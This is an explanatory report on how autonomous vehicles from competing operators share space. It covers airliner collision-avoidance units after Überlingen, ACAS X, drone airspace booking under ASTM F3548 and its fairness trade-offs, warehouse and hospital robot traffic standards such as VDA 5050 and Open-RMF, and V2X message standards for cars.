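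The Boeing's crew followed their unit's instructions and reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, which quotes the German report, adds that the copilot then twice urged the captain to descend, the second time with "descend hard", and that the control column went fully forward about two seconds before impact. The Tupolev's unit had called for a steeper climb eight seconds before impact.

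One crew followed its collision-avoidance unit and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed either one. Their rules conflicted, as the two companies' rules did on the one-lane street. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous, and national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, more widely than anyone else.

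A near-collision seventeen months earlier, near Yaizu in Japan, had been a warning. A Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend, against its unit's advice, while a DC-10 descended on its own unit's advice. The crews saw each other and swerved in time, but the sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre against it. They report "TCAS RA", the controller answers "Roger", and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Putting the advisory first makes sense because a TCAS unit updates its picture every second, whereas ground radar takes 4 to 10 seconds, and a controller may not know that an advisory exists.

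Engineers also changed the software. The version aboard both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse a failing advisory, but not while the two aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other's altitude. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar) credits European analysts with reporting this weakness and proposing the fix. In version 7.1, a unit that detects this situation reverses the advisory of the crew that is complying and changes the other crew's advisory to match what that crew is already doing. It does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain. In this one situation, the software sets aside the address rule, because one aircraft is not following the role its address assigned.

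Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. In comments published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, Boeing argued that the new instruction could cause excessive manoeuvres and further advisories, but accepted that the reversal change was a modest safety gain. Europe required both changes in new aircraft from March 2012 and in all the airliners concerned from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

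The units agree on directions more reliably than pilots follow them. In EUROCONTROL's radar data, only 55% of first advisories had the correct response after eight seconds. The rest includes cases where pilots moved in the right direction but too gently or too hard, and a weak climb still helps if the other aircraft descends. Moving in the wrong direction is more dangerous, and EUROCONTROL warns that inappropriate responses can create more risk than having no unit at all.

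### A successor that looks up its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded ACAS X, a replacement for TCAS II, since 2009. TCAS II applies hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advice for each situation in advance. Katz (2025) counts both systems among the solutions that regulators have accepted.

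The method is dynamic programming. A state *s* records the time left, the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds and the current advisory. The computer starts at the closest point, where it can tell a collision from a miss, and works backwards using

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

Here *J*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s*, *C* is the immediate cost of advice *a*, which can be "no advisory", and *P* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next. The sum includes everything that could still happen, so it accounts for the unit's option to wait a second before advising.

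In a simplified example that uses invented penalties and leaves out the option of waiting, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000,000 points and an advisory carries 50. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 without an advisory and 1 in 100,000 with one, the average penalty is 100 for staying silent and 60 for advising, so the unit should advise. If both chances are ten times smaller, the average penalties are 10 and 51, so it should stay silent. Comparing penalties this way is how ACAS X can omit some of the unnecessary alerts that TCAS II produces.

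Each aircraft carries the finished table. In flight, the unit estimates the probable positions and speeds of the aircraft and looks up the penalty for each possible action. It then adds further penalties for things such as low altitude and messages from the other aircraft, and selects the action with the lowest total. The process involves no randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same advice.

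ACAS Xa, the airliner version, reaches its decisions differently from TCAS II, but the two can still agree because they exchange the same kind of message about passing above or below and use the same address priority. A TCAS II unit becomes more sensitive if the other aircraft reports a higher sensitivity level than its own, so ACAS Xa always reports a low one to avoid altering the older unit's decisions. ACAS Xu, for large drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, but it coordinates only the climbs and descents with an airliner's unit.

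The small-drone version, ACAS sXu, does not coordinate with airliners. EUROCONTROL explains that it is for drones without transponders, which airliners' units cannot detect. In effect the drone always gives way, since only the drone can detect the other aircraft. ACAS sXu keeps a larger protected zone around crewed aircraft and large drones than around other small drones. Two small drones are in a more equal position and would need to exchange messages, but the radio link for this did not yet exist in April 2025. Drone operators also try to separate their flights before take-off.

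### Risk and adoption

Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare for a simple before-and-after count, so most risk figures are estimates. *Airborne collision avoidance system*, a web page that seems to repost EUROCONTROL material, says these systems cut the risk of a mid-air collision in Europe by a factor of about five. A 2006 study cited by EUROCONTROL estimated that fitting TCAS II to helicopters could reduce their collision rate by a factor of two to three.

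The case for ACAS Xa rests on simulation. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, reports that evaluators ran ACAS Xa through the same safety simulation they had used for TCAS II version 7.1. ICAO's rules have allowed ACAS Xa since November 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives American operators guidance on using both generations. In April 2025, however, EUROCONTROL considered it unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not specified when they would have units to sell.

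### Which conditions hold on a street

TCAS II only has to keep two aircraft from colliding for about half a minute, during which the pilots set aside their route and the controller's instructions. Unlike an airliner, a robotaxi can stop and wait, but after avoiding a collision it still has to get past the other car.

Airlines also have little reason to compete for low addresses, because neither airline cares much whether its aircraft goes up or down. On the one-lane street, the car with the lower number would always go first, so each company would want low numbers for its fleet. A rule for the street would have to share the advantage, for example by letting the car with the lower number go first on even dates and the car with the higher number go first on odd dates.

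Having only two main options carries over better to cars. When two cars meet at a gap and one signals that it will wait, the obvious choice for the other is to go. Ranking cars by number would even work for the three cars in Austin, or for four cars at a crossing, because it avoids the circle of waiting cars that the yield-to-the-right rule creates. It would not give a boxed-in car room to reverse. TCAS II has been used less with groups than with pairs. Fewer than 1% of its resolution advisories involve several threats, and it exchanges messages with each equipped aircraft separately.

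Robotaxi companies have no equivalent mandatory standard. European Union (2025) rules require TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa in turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. The rules exempt drones, and EUROCONTROL warns that some drone makers' own avoidance systems may give instructions that conflict with TCAS II's. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes MOPS for airborne collision avoidance systems* reports that EUROCAE planned requirements to make different designs work together. A standard can help vehicles that carry a unit even if many other street users never will. TCAS II, for example, issues advisories against any aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude, even one that cannot coordinate.

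A collision-avoidance unit cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, an Embraer business jet and a Boeing 737 collided over Brazil while flying in opposite directions at the same altitude. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's unit could not detect the jet. The Embraer landed, but all 154 people on the Boeing died.

Certification makes each unit's behaviour predictable to the others, but it also slows repairs. Waymo could fix a fault like the one in the reversal software far sooner than Europe did, by updating its whole fleet at once. However, if companies shared a rule and each updated its part on its own schedule, the parts might become incompatible.

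Robotaxi companies would also have to decide which instructions take priority, as aviation did after Überlingen. Suppose a Waymo has agreed by message to wait for a Zoox, and a remote employee who doesn't know about the agreement then tells it to proceed. The employee is in the same position as the controller in Zurich. Both companies would need to have adopted the same rule beforehand for whether the car follows the agreement or the employee.

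## Delivery drones of competing operators in one airspace

Competing delivery companies settle before take-off whose drone may use which stretch of air, whereas airliners' collision-avoidance units agree in flight. The drones fly below 400 feet, mostly where no air traffic controller separates them, and each company has its own aircraft and software. The companies share a method for booking airspace from the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21), published in 2021 by ASTM, an international standards organisation.

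A drone company takes part through a planning service, software that files flight plans and exchanges them with rivals' planning services. The company can run its own service or hire one.

### One flight from plan to landing

Suppose one company has booked a grocery flight, and a rival wants to send a pizza along a route that crosses it above a road junction. The pizza company's planning service describes the flight as a chain of overlapping boxes of airspace, each with a start and an end time. ASTM calls each box a 4D volume and the whole chain an operational intent. The start time is the earliest the drone could enter the box and the end time is the latest it could leave, which allows for wind, navigation errors and a late departure. The pizza flight's box above the junction covers heights from 200 to 300 feet between 14:05 and 14:09.

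The planning service then checks for other bookings nearby by querying the discovery and synchronization service, a shared directory kept in several synchronized copies. The directory holds only each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the planning service that manages it. This approximate search catches every real overlap but sometimes flags a plan that is only close. Here it points to the grocery company's planning service, and the pizza company's service requests the exact boxes directly from that service. Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS Platform governance, quality control protocols for UTM/U-space data exchange detailed* describes a Linux Foundation project that develops open-source tools for connecting such systems.

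The grocery flight's box above the junction covers 150 to 250 feet, from 14:03 to 14:07. It overlaps the other flight's box between 200 and 250 feet from 14:05 to 14:07. The standard counts this as a conflict, although the drones would probably not have met. If each drone takes 20 seconds to cross its box and is equally likely to do so at any point in its four minutes, there is about an 8% chance that both will be in their boxes at the same moment.

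The flights have equal priority and the grocery company planned first, so the pizza flight has to change. ASTM deliberately lets each company decide how. The pizza drone could enter the box three minutes later (at 14:08), fly over the grocery flight at 260 to 360 feet, or go around the junction. If the planning service finds no free route, the flight cannot go ahead as planned.

If the pizza company chooses the delay, its planning service must send the directory the current version number of every nearby plan when it registers the new one. A plan gets a new number whenever it changes. If a third company registered a flight a moment earlier, the pizza company's list is out of date, so the directory rejects the filing and the planning service has to check again. This breaks ties even when two companies file almost simultaneously. The drone companies rely on one common record of who filed first,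 unlike two robotaxis at a stop line, which may each calculate that they arrived first.

The pizza flight is now "accepted". It becomes "activated" when the company is ready to start and "ended" when the drone has finished.

Now suppose a gust pushes the grocery drone out of its boxes at 14:06. Its planning service marks the flight as "nonconforming" and adds a box covering where the drone may go. This box may overlap other flights, because it reports what is happening. The pizza company receives a notice, can request the grocery drone's position, and must decide for itself whether to wait, reroute or do nothing. So the company that kept to its plan may have to react. If the grocery drone gets back into its booked boxes, its flight becomes "activated" again. If it stays out too long, the flight becomes "contingent" and can only end.

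### Flights that outrank others

Planning first decides who goes first only among flights of equal priority. ASTM expects the regulator to define the priority levels and to decide whether flights at the same level may overlap. A lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one, even if the higher-priority flight files later. For example, if a medical drone needs the junction at 14:04, the grocery flight must replan.

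This gives companies a reason to call their own deliveries urgent. An archived product document from the drone company DroneUp describes a safeguard for a system with two priority levels, low and high. An operator that wants to use the high level must submit a justification to a committee for the shared airspace. Its high-priority plans may then overlap low-priority flights, including those already under way.

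The European Union has written a similar order into law. Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, lets member states designate zones called U-space airspace. Operators there need authorization for each flight from a certified service provider, which approves a flight only if it does not intersect one already authorized. Police, firefighting, medical and other special flights have priority, and requests with equal priority are handled in the order they arrive.

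In the United States, which drone goes first has so far depended on agreements between companies, supervised by the regulator. Operators and planning services in the FAA's test area near Dallas signed a letter of intent to share data, according to an agency briefing. The United States and Europe may still end up using the same technology, since European guidance names ASTM's traffic management standard as a possible means of compliance, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2023).

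### Shared flights near Dallas

In July 2024 the FAA authorized Zipline and Alphabet's Wing to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas, and called this a first for American aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, the FAA has accepted the use of the planning system by ANRA Technologies, DroneUp, Wing and Zipline. In May 2025 Wing announced that it and its competitor Flytrex had begun daily commercial flights in overlapping areas, using software that exchanged plans and adjusted routes without manual coordination between the companies (Wing, 2025).

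*Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports figures that Flytrex has since released. In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 delivery flights in overlapping airspace over the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie, with no conflicts. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. By January the wider programme had 17 planning services and operators.

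The standard should produce zero conflicts, since the planning services should reject plans that overlap. McNabb's article does not include more informative figures, such as how many flights the companies had to delay or drop and how often drones left their boxes. The 8,000 flights are also too few to show that collisions are acceptably rare. Even if none ended in a collision, the true rate could be as high as one in 2,700 flights at the 95% confidence level.

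The system may not have been fully automatic at first. CNA, a nonprofit research organisation, reported to the FAA in *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025) that operators near Dallas resolved conflicts manually, case by case. CNA's project ended in September 2025, so this may describe earlier practice or other operators. Wing and Flytrex also have a commercial interest in presenting the system as fully automatic.

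### The advantage of booking early

F3548-21 contains no requirements for fairness, as ASTM acknowledges. For now, planning services only have to log data that could inform later fairness rules. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) points out that first come, first served disadvantages operators that plan at short notice, although it can seem fair because every operator has the same chance to be first. A parcel company can book tomorrow's flights tonight, but a restaurant can't book a flight until a customer orders. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites earlier research in which delays differed between fleets depending on when they had filed their flight plans.

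The rule can also reward a company for booking more than it needs. ASTM intends the boxes to be as small and short as safety allows, because larger ones waste airspace. But the monitoring it describes checks whether drones leave their boxes too often, and a company that books oversized boxes would pass easily.

CNA simulated one possible remedy, an hourly lottery. Shortly before each hour, the software collects all requests to depart in that hour and draws a random order among those with equal priority. Filing two days ahead then gives no advantage over filing two hours ahead. CNA compared the lottery with first come, first served over many simulated days, the busiest of which had 250 flights. Of these, 232 were food or parcel deliveries at the lowest of four priority levels. Food companies filed 15 or 30 minutes before departure, and parcel companies between 30 minutes and two hours before.

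At this density, the lottery reduced the share of cancelled flights by 84% but increased the share of rescheduled flights by 86%. (One passage of CNA's report describes a fall in rescheduling, but the detailed results and the table of findings both show a rise.) A late delivery is usually better for an operator than none, so this looks like an improvement. The fairness objection remains, because CNA's results do not separate food flights from parcel flights.

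The lottery may even be worse for some operators that plan late. If a company files a flight in the same hour it wants to depart, the software moves the flight to the next hour. This would happen to three in four flights filed 15 minutes ahead. CNA's simulated emergency flights were all filed 15 minutes ahead, and CNA suggests studying a hybrid that schedules emergency flights immediately and the rest by lottery.

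CNA also tried both methods with real drones at a range near Fairbanks, Alaska, in July 2025. The pilots preferred the lottery because changes arrived at predictable times, whereas under first come, first served an urgent flight could displace theirs minutes before departure. But they waited longer for a final answer with the lottery, 36 minutes on average compared with 12 in the matching first come, first served run. Each run had only 20 planned flights, and weather disrupted several of them, so these averages are rough.

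Smaller bookings also help. CNA split some flights into the trip out, the task and the trip back, so that each one did not reserve its whole route for the whole time. Under first come, first served, this reduced cancellations by 35% but increased rescheduling by 63%. The absolute level of crowding in all these simulations is probably too high, because CNA did not let drones avoid conflicts by flying at different heights.

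In the simulations, priority levels cut cancellations of urgent flights by 91% but raised total cancellations by 16%, because urgent flights displaced ordinary deliveries. On the last day in Alaska, CNA let the pilots choose their own filing times. Higher-priority flights displaced the commercial delivery pilot so often that this pilot combined several deliveries into one flight, which went outside the airspace booked for them. If the rules leave an operator with no practical way to fly, it may stop following them, making everyone else's plans less reliable.

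An auction would give the airspace to whoever values it most, or at least to whoever can pay most. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* notes that some people consider this fair because only the bids matter, while others object that some operators have far more money than others. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) suggests, as future work, adjusting an aircraft's priority from one flight to the next according to how far it has had to detour. This would reward a company for past waiting, much as alternating dates would on the one-lane street.

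Regulators would still have to decide what counts as fair. Suppose one schedule is worth 10 points to a parcel company and 2 to a restaurant, and another is worth 5 and 2.5. The second is better under an egalitarian standard, which compares schedules by the score of the worst-off operator. The first is better under proportional fairness, which adds up percentage gains and losses, because in switching to the second the parcel company loses 50% and the restaurant gains only 25%. ASTM's planned revision of F3548-21 lists priority, negotiation and fairness among its topics, but this does not show which definition of fairness ASTM will choose.

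### Encounters that planning misses

ASTM estimates that planning makes midair collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely under assumptions like those in its safety analysis. The result depends heavily on what share of drones take part and how often they stray from their plans. If 90% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both are taking part in 81% of encounters. Planning cannot prevent collisions in the other 19%, so it reduces the risk by at most a factor of about five. A hundredfold reduction would require at least 99.5% of drones to take part.

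In Alaska, the drones flew on average 21% of their path outside their boxes, while F3548-21 requires them to stay inside 95% of the time. The pilots had to judge the boundaries by eye because their control screens did not show the boxes. Delivery drones that follow a route computed from the same plan should stray much less.

The system also depends on planning services responding to one another. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on a field test of the standard, called for more work on availability arbitration, the procedure for determining that a planning service is down.

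Some aircraft, such as hobbyists' drones and low-flying helicopters, never file a plan. F3548-21 covers a crewed flight only if somebody has marked off its airspace in advance. For other encounters, a drone needs detect-and-avoid equipment, which finds nearby aircraft and steers the drone away from them. Like an airliner's collision-avoidance unit, this equipment acts when aircraft come close to each other, and it needs a rule for which one should move.

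The FAA has proposed such a rule in Part 108, its draft regulation for flights beyond the pilot's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the American policy institute CSIS, explains that most commercial operators now need an individual waiver for these flights. Part 108 would create a regular approval process. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 but missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by a presidential order, according to DroneXL (2026). On 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final text had been under White House review since July.

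Drones currently have to give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. This is the most contested provision, according to DroneXL. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the controlled airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas.

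The case for the change is that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but needs cameras, microphones or radar to detect one that doesn't. However, a pilot may not see a small drone in time to avoid it. If neither aircraft can detect the other, it makes no difference which one is legally required to yield. The FAA reopened the public comment period in January 2026 to ask specifically about position broadcasts and right of way. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's plans for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

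## Warehouse and hospital robots under a common traffic manager

The owner of a factory or hospital can require every robot on the premises to obey one traffic manager, which nobody has done for the robotaxis in Austin. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) reports that a factory typically has 50 to 200 mobile robots of four to eight types, often from different vendors. The robots carry parts along shared lanes at walking pace. A task takes 3 to 20 minutes, and delays can add as much as five minutes.

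Many of these robots came with control software that did not coordinate with other makers' software. The industry has since developed several ways to connect them. The German interface VDA 5050 lets one central program assign the right to move. With the free software Open-RMF, each fleet plans its own routes, and fleets negotiate when their routes conflict. Under the American MassRobotics standard, robots mainly share their status with each other.

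### A released route and a planned one

VDA 5050 specifies the messages between robots and a central program called the fleet control. The German industry associations for carmakers (VDA) and machinery makers (VDMA) develop it, and its use is voluntary. The current version, 3.0.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

The fleet control holds a map of the site made of nodes (points) and edges (the stretches between them). An order lists the nodes and edges a robot should follow and marks each one as released or not. The robot may drive the released part, called the "base", but may not yet enter the rest of the planned route, called the "horizon". It must stop at the last node of the base unless the fleet control has extended the base by then. According to van Duijkeren and colleagues, a typical base is only about 6 metres long.

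The fleet control cannot take back the base, the part of the route it has released to a robot. Wireless messages may arrive late or not at all, so it has to assume that the robot has already driven that part. It can send a cancellation, but the VDA considers this unreliable for the same reason. It can change the horizon, the planned part it has not yet released, at any time.

For example, suppose a corridor is 80 metres long and one robot wide. A forklift from one maker is in a waiting bay beside the west entrance, and a tow tractor from another is in a bay beside the east entrance. Both travel at 1 metre per second. The fleet control picks the forklift to go first and releases its whole route, up to a node beyond the far end. The tractor receives an order whose base ends at its waiting bay, with the corridor in the horizon, so it waits. As the forklift passes each node, it removes that node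 from the status it reports. After about 80 seconds it reports that it has left the corridor, and the fleet control sends the tractor an update that releases the corridor.

Neither robot has a rule for who goes first, and the tractor doesn't need to detect the forklift or identify its maker. One program decides for both, so they can't both be treated as first, even if they arrive at the same instant.

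Version 3.0.0 extends this to robots that plan their own paths. The site can mark the corridor as a release zone, which a robot must ask to enter. The fleet control can grant, queue or reject the request, and it can put an expiry time on the permission or revoke it later. A robot that gets no answer must stay out. If permission ends while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the site configured the zone. Stopping is the default, but a robot that stopped in a one-lane corridor would block it.

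VDA 5050 does not cover how the fleet control should choose between the forklift and the tractor. It leaves out priorities, routing, deadlock resolution, safety requirements and connections to doors and lifts. Two factories can therefore both comply with it and have very different traffic.

### Looking far enough ahead

If the traffic manager released the corridor to both robots six metres at a time, they would stop nose to nose in the middle after about 40 seconds, and one would have to back out. A manager that checks for conflicts only 30 seconds ahead could allow this, because the robots would already be in the corridor when it detected the conflict.

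Bonetti, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles*, measured how much this matters. They tested a central manager on three realistic plant layouts in the control software of the Italian company TecnoFerrari, for about ten hours per trial. One version looked 30 seconds ahead in open areas but further ahead for any vehicle in a narrow corridor. Another looked 30 seconds ahead everywhere.

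| Layout | Vehicles | Deadlocks, with and without corridor look-ahead | Tasks per hour, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, narrow corridors | 5 | 5 and 17 | 201 and 184 |
| Medium, narrow corridors | 10 | 7 and 26 | 272 and 241 |
| Large, one-way lanes | 20 | 2 and 2 | 338 and 339 |

The extra look-ahead made no difference where all the lanes were one-way, because vehicles don't meet head-on there. A site with room for one-way lanes can get most of the benefit from its floor plan, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did with their grid.

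The full system, which also looks further ahead in open areas when it has spare computing time, did somewhat better. It completed 208 tasks an hour in the small plant and 283 in the medium one. TecnoFerrari's existing rules, which mostly reserve stretches of lane for whichever vehicle requests them first, completed 188 and 255. These figures leave out the time vehicles spent stuck in undetected or unresolved deadlocks, so they probably understate the full system's advantage, because the company's rules have no procedure for resolving deadlocks.

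Better management did not remove the limits of the building. When Bonetti and colleagues increased the small plant's fleet from five vehicles to seven, output fell from 208 tasks an hour to 189 and deadlocks rose from three to eight. The software could not resolve two of the eight, and staff have to move the vehicles by hand when that happens.

The vehicles in the two larger layouts differed in size, but the study does not test robots from different manufacturers. It shows how much a good traffic manager helps when every vehicle follows its instructions. Comparable figures for fleets from several manufacturers are hard to find.

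### Fleets that negotiate

Some vendors do not want another company's software to direct their robots. *Frequently Asked Questions* from OSRF, the foundation behind Open-RMF, explains that vendors are often responsible for keeping their systems running, so they may see sharing computers with a rival as an unacceptable liability. Many robots also cannot accept a new route from an outside system.

According to the *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* (2026), work on Open-RMF began in 2018 with money from Singapore's Ministry of Health, which wanted robots from several vendors to share hospital corridors, doors and lifts. Each fleet keeps its own planner. A program called a fleet adapter posts the robots' intended routes, with times, to a shared schedule, and the other fleets plan around them. The adapter also signals a door to open, sends the robot through once the door is open, and then has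 the door closed.

Delays can still make two routes clash. Suppose the forklift is due in the corridor from 10:00:00 to 10:01:20, and the tractor, running late, now expects to enter from the other end at 10:00:20. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* and the foundation's answers to common questions describe what happens next:

1. The schedule detects the clash and notifies both fleets.
2. Each fleet submits the route it prefers, and each responds with a route that fits around the other's. The tractor could wait until 10:01:20, a delay of 60 seconds. If the tractor went first, the forklift would have to wait until 10:01:40, a delay of 100 seconds.
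3. A fleet that cannot fit around a proposal rejects it and sends back routes it could follow, usually between 10 and 200. The other fleet then looks for a new proposal that is compatible with at least one of them.
4. A separate program, the judge, picks a combination. By default it chooses the smallest total delay and gives no robot priority, so the forklift goes first.

If the tractor's planner finds a detour that adds only 45 seconds, the fleet can offer that instead and the judge will choose it. A hospital can also install a judge that always puts emergency tasks first. Under the default rule, however, a fleet that exaggerates its own delays would win more often. This matters less in a hospital than on a public street, because every vendor involved is selling to the hospital.

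Fleets can take part without giving Open-RMF full control of their robots. Some let it pause and resume their robots but not reroute them. Others are "read only" and report their movements but accept no commands. OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space. If there were two, Open-RMF could not make either yield to the other.

### When negotiation fails

A negotiation can also end without an agreement if a planner takes too long to find a solution and forfeits. In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, the user alex-roba complained that the robots then kept following their conflicting plans instead of stopping.

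An Open-RMF developer, mxgrey, replied in February 2025 that this was deliberate. Vendors had worried that the software would diminish their robots' abilities, and had given assurances that the robots could avoid collisions and keep a safe distance on their own. The developers expected robots that failed to agree to settle at a safe distance and try again.

The project's developers changed their minds after seeing robots in deployment. According to mxgrey, robots often had blind spots or reacted late, and some emergency-stop margins were too small to prevent dangerous collisions. Robots could resolve their own conflicts only where they had plenty of space. Negotiations were also hardest to resolve once two robots were face to face, so letting them drive closer caused more delay than it saved. This is one developer's summary and gives no incident counts, but it is fairly convincing because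 mxgrey is admitting problems with the project's own design.

As a stopgap, the developers added mutex groups, areas that only one robot may enter at a time, even if the negotiation would allow more. For the forklift and the tractor, a mutex group has the same effect as a VDA 5050 release zone.

The planned rewrite goes further in this direction. Its roadmap, posted in April 2026, has six stages, starting with a traffic planner for mixed groups of robots and ending with negotiation between independently built planners. A companion proposal, *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation*, borrows the base and the horizon from VDA 5050. The developers seem to have concluded that most sites need a common traffic manager to assign turns, and they hope this approach will also handle denser traffic. *The State of Open-RMF*, a 2024 ROSCon presentation, listed hospitals, malls and airports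 as suitable for the existing system, but not dense warehouses.

### Sharing status, and the new ISO standard

MassRobotics, an American robotics organisation, published version 1.0 of its interoperability standard in May 2021, which still seems to be the latest version. Choi, of the navigation company BlueBotics, notes that compliance is voluntary. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* lists Locus Robotics, Seegrid and Mobile Industrial Robots among the companies in the working group. Under the standard, a robot identifies itself in one message and then reports its status, including where it is heading.

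MassRobotics says that robots can also share "rules of the road". But status reports alone would not get the forklift and the tractor through the corridor, because each could learn that the other was coming and both might then wait. Open-RMF's developers propose treating robots that offer only this interface as read-only, so other robots would have to work around them.

ISO (2026) also published an international standard, ISO 21423, on 14 October 2026, three years after the project began. It sets requirements for communication among industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers, and other equipment such as lifts and automatic doors, which VDA 5050 leaves out. It contains no navigation or safety requirements, so it probably lets whichever manager the site uses decide which robot goes first. It excludes medical applications and assumes that the public is not normally present, which rules out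 most hospital corridors.

### What a site gives up

When the common manager fails, robots stop under VDA 5050 but keep working under Open-RMF. A VDA 5050 robot that loses its connection drives to the end of its base and stops. That is safe, but if the fleet control goes down, every robot on the floor stops within metres. In *Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over*, JGUO006 described shutting down Open-RMF's schedule program in a test. A backup took over, and when JGUO006 shut that down too, the robots finished their tasks and even started new ones. A developer explained that the robots no longer had any information about each other's plans and would be fine only if they got lucky, which means the forklift and the tractor could both enter the corridor.

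Robots under a common manager also can't make full use of their own planning. A robot that could steer around a pallet may have to stop behind it if it must keep to a fixed line. Version 3.0.0 of VDA 5050 lets the fleet control define a strip on either side of the line where the robot can avoid obstacles, and it lets more capable robots plan freely between nodes. Open-RMF's developers propose "safe zones", which would give each robot as much free space as the others can spare. Neither idea has much of a track record yet. In VDA's announcement of version 3.0, Andreas Scherb of VDMA said that the association was keen to see how the new version would perform in practice.

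The third drawback is dependence on whoever runs the manager. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from KIT, the German university that oversees the specification's development, presents the interface as a way to end dependence, because a buyer is no longer tied to one robot maker, and makers gain customers who already own other brands. Van Duijkeren and colleagues add that a site can replace the fleet control too. However, the site would then have to set up its routes, priorities and deadlock rules again, because VDA 5050 doesn't standardize them.

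Singapore's health ministry has recognised one system, RoMi-H, as the integration platform for all public healthcare institutions, according to Changi General Hospital's *RoMi-H Empanelment Programme 2026* (2026). The hospital and its partners developed RoMi-H, which builds on Open-RMF. *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* (Wong, 2022) reports that the hospital had to build dedicated lifts when it started using robots in 2015, and that its chief executive said this was no longer feasible with many brands.

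Companies that want to install robots through RoMi-H must first qualify. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware For Healthcare (RoMi-H) Empanelment Program 2025* (2025) sets out a day of competency tests, a second day of practical scenarios for newcomers, and a fee of 2,000 or 4,000 Singapore dollars. Certification lasts two years, and the hospital can revoke it if a company's skills lapse. The program gives one institution a say over who may connect robots in every public hospital, but it also tests whether installers can keep two makes of robot from blocking a ward corridor.

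## Standards for messages and safe distances between cars

Unlike a factory, a public road has no owner who can make every vehicle obey one traffic manager, and its cars come from dozens of makers. Engineers have tried two ways to give these cars a shared convention. One is a set of radio messages for exchanging plans and negotiating. The other is a set of assumptions about what another car might do, which lets a car calculate a safe distance even if the other car sends no messages.

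### From position reports to agreements

The simplest radio message is the basic safety message, in which a car broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking to every receiver in range, typically ten times a second. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the format in its standard J2735, the *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024). V2X stands for "vehicle-to-everything". Other J2735 messages carry maps, the timing of traffic lights and requests for a green signal. SAE revised the standard in September 2024 to make it compatible again with the 2020 edition. Compatibility between editions matters because cars stay in use for many years and have to process messages from much newer ones.

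A basic safety message covers only what a car is doing now, so the receiver has to guess what it will do next. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), or J3216, covers fuller kinds of cooperation as well. It has four classes:

- Status-sharing: a car or roadside device reports the current situation. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives the example of a device at a crosswalk that alerts cars to an approaching pedestrian.
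- Intent-sharing: a car broadcasts what it plans to do, such as its path for the next few seconds.
- Agreement-seeking: one car proposes a joint plan, and the others accept or refuse.
- Prescriptive: an authorised sender gives an order, as a red light does.

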